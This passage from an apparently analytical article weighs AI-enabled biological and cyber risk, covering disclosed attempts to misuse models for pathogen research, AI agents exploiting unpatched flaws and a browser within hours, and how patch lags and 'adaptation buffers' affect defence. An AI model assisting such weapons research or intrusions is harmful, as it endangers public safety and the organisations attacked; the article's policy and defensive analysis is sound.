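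### Why the absence of biological attacks is weak evidence

An attack with a biological weapon also requires physical steps. Someone with enough tacit know-how has to obtain materials and a laboratory, produce the agent and deliver it.

There is no publicly confirmed case of AI helping in a biological attack. The public evidence consists of attempts to use AI for worrying research, such as the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In one, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the company blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. A grant application is far from a weapon, but Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. According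 to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which quotes him, earlier examples of biological misuse came mostly from research settings.

The absence of an attack would be reassuring if attacks were normally frequent, but they are very rare. If they happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

e^(−λt).

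If there would be an average of one attack every ten years without AI, and AI doubles that rate, the chance of a year without an attack falls only from 90% to 82%. One quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the rate hasn't doubled. It would take about 11 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower rate by three to one. By contrast, an increase like the one in Japan's breach reports becomes visible within days.

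The most capable open-weight models have also been public for only a few months. A group that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and began laboratory work immediately might still be at an early stage. Failed attempts often stay secret, and governments may not announce the plots they stop. Anthropic learned of its cases only because the users chose a model it monitors.

### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in 2025 that governments should not rely on stopping the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, because each one gets cheaper to reach over time. She calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants societies to use it to strengthen their defences.

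Project Glasswing, which found more than 10,000 flaws, was an attempt to use such a buffer. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed it and written and distributed a fix, and the owners of affected systems have installed that fix. Software makers have sped up their part of this work. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. Nobody can count the attacks prevented by finding and fixing these flaws.

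Installation is often the slower part. If half of the remaining unpatched systems receive a fix every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

2^(−t/h).

The table applies this to lags of four and seven months, using illustrative values of h and assuming the fix was ready on the first day.

| Time for half the remaining systems to be patched | Still exposed after four months | Still exposed after seven months |
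|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 1% |
| 90 days | 40% | 20% |

Organisations that patch quickly can remove most of their exposure even within the shorter lag. Slow ones would gain much more from patching faster than from three extra months. An attacker who tries every system will find the few that remain unpatched.

Browsers are relatively easy to protect because they can update themselves. Browser makers can release updates more often to shorten the delay that the Firefox experiment exploited. But GLM-5.3's fastest success took 12 hours, so even daily updates would leave a short time in which an attack could work. Hospital equipment and factory controls are much harder to protect, since their owners often can't switch them off to install an update. Websites can have a milder form of this problem. The Canadian government warned in November that it might have to take some public pages offline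 while it installed patches, Otto reports.

Defenders could in principle use the same AI models to respond faster. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little when an agent breaks something, while a defender's agent could shut down the business it is supposed to protect. The FBI advises a compromise in which basic measures, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, run automatically and staff review them afterwards.

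The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber skills is long enough to fix many individual flaws, but too short to replace old equipment or retrain an organisation. However, this autumn's attacks suggest that many victims had enough time to protect themselves but did not use it. Chmura warned on 28 April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, gave a similar warning in June. Months later, agents were still getting in through old weaknesses that standard security practice would have removed.

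In biology, the physical work gives defenders extra time. A hacker can use a new model on the day of its release, but someone planning a biological attack has to spend months in a laboratory, during which a supplier, a colleague or the police might notice. Defenders can therefore prepare during the models' lag and then during the months of laboratory work.

Defences against pathogens are also much slower to deploy than software updates. Western countries authorised their first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was a record, but still longer than a lag of four to seven months. Developers also can't start on a specific vaccine until they know which pathogen to expect. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and disease monitoring help against many pathogens, but they take years to fund and build. Screening DNA orders is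 the nearest thing to a quick fix, since suppliers can update their checks within weeks, but it covers only the suppliers that take part.
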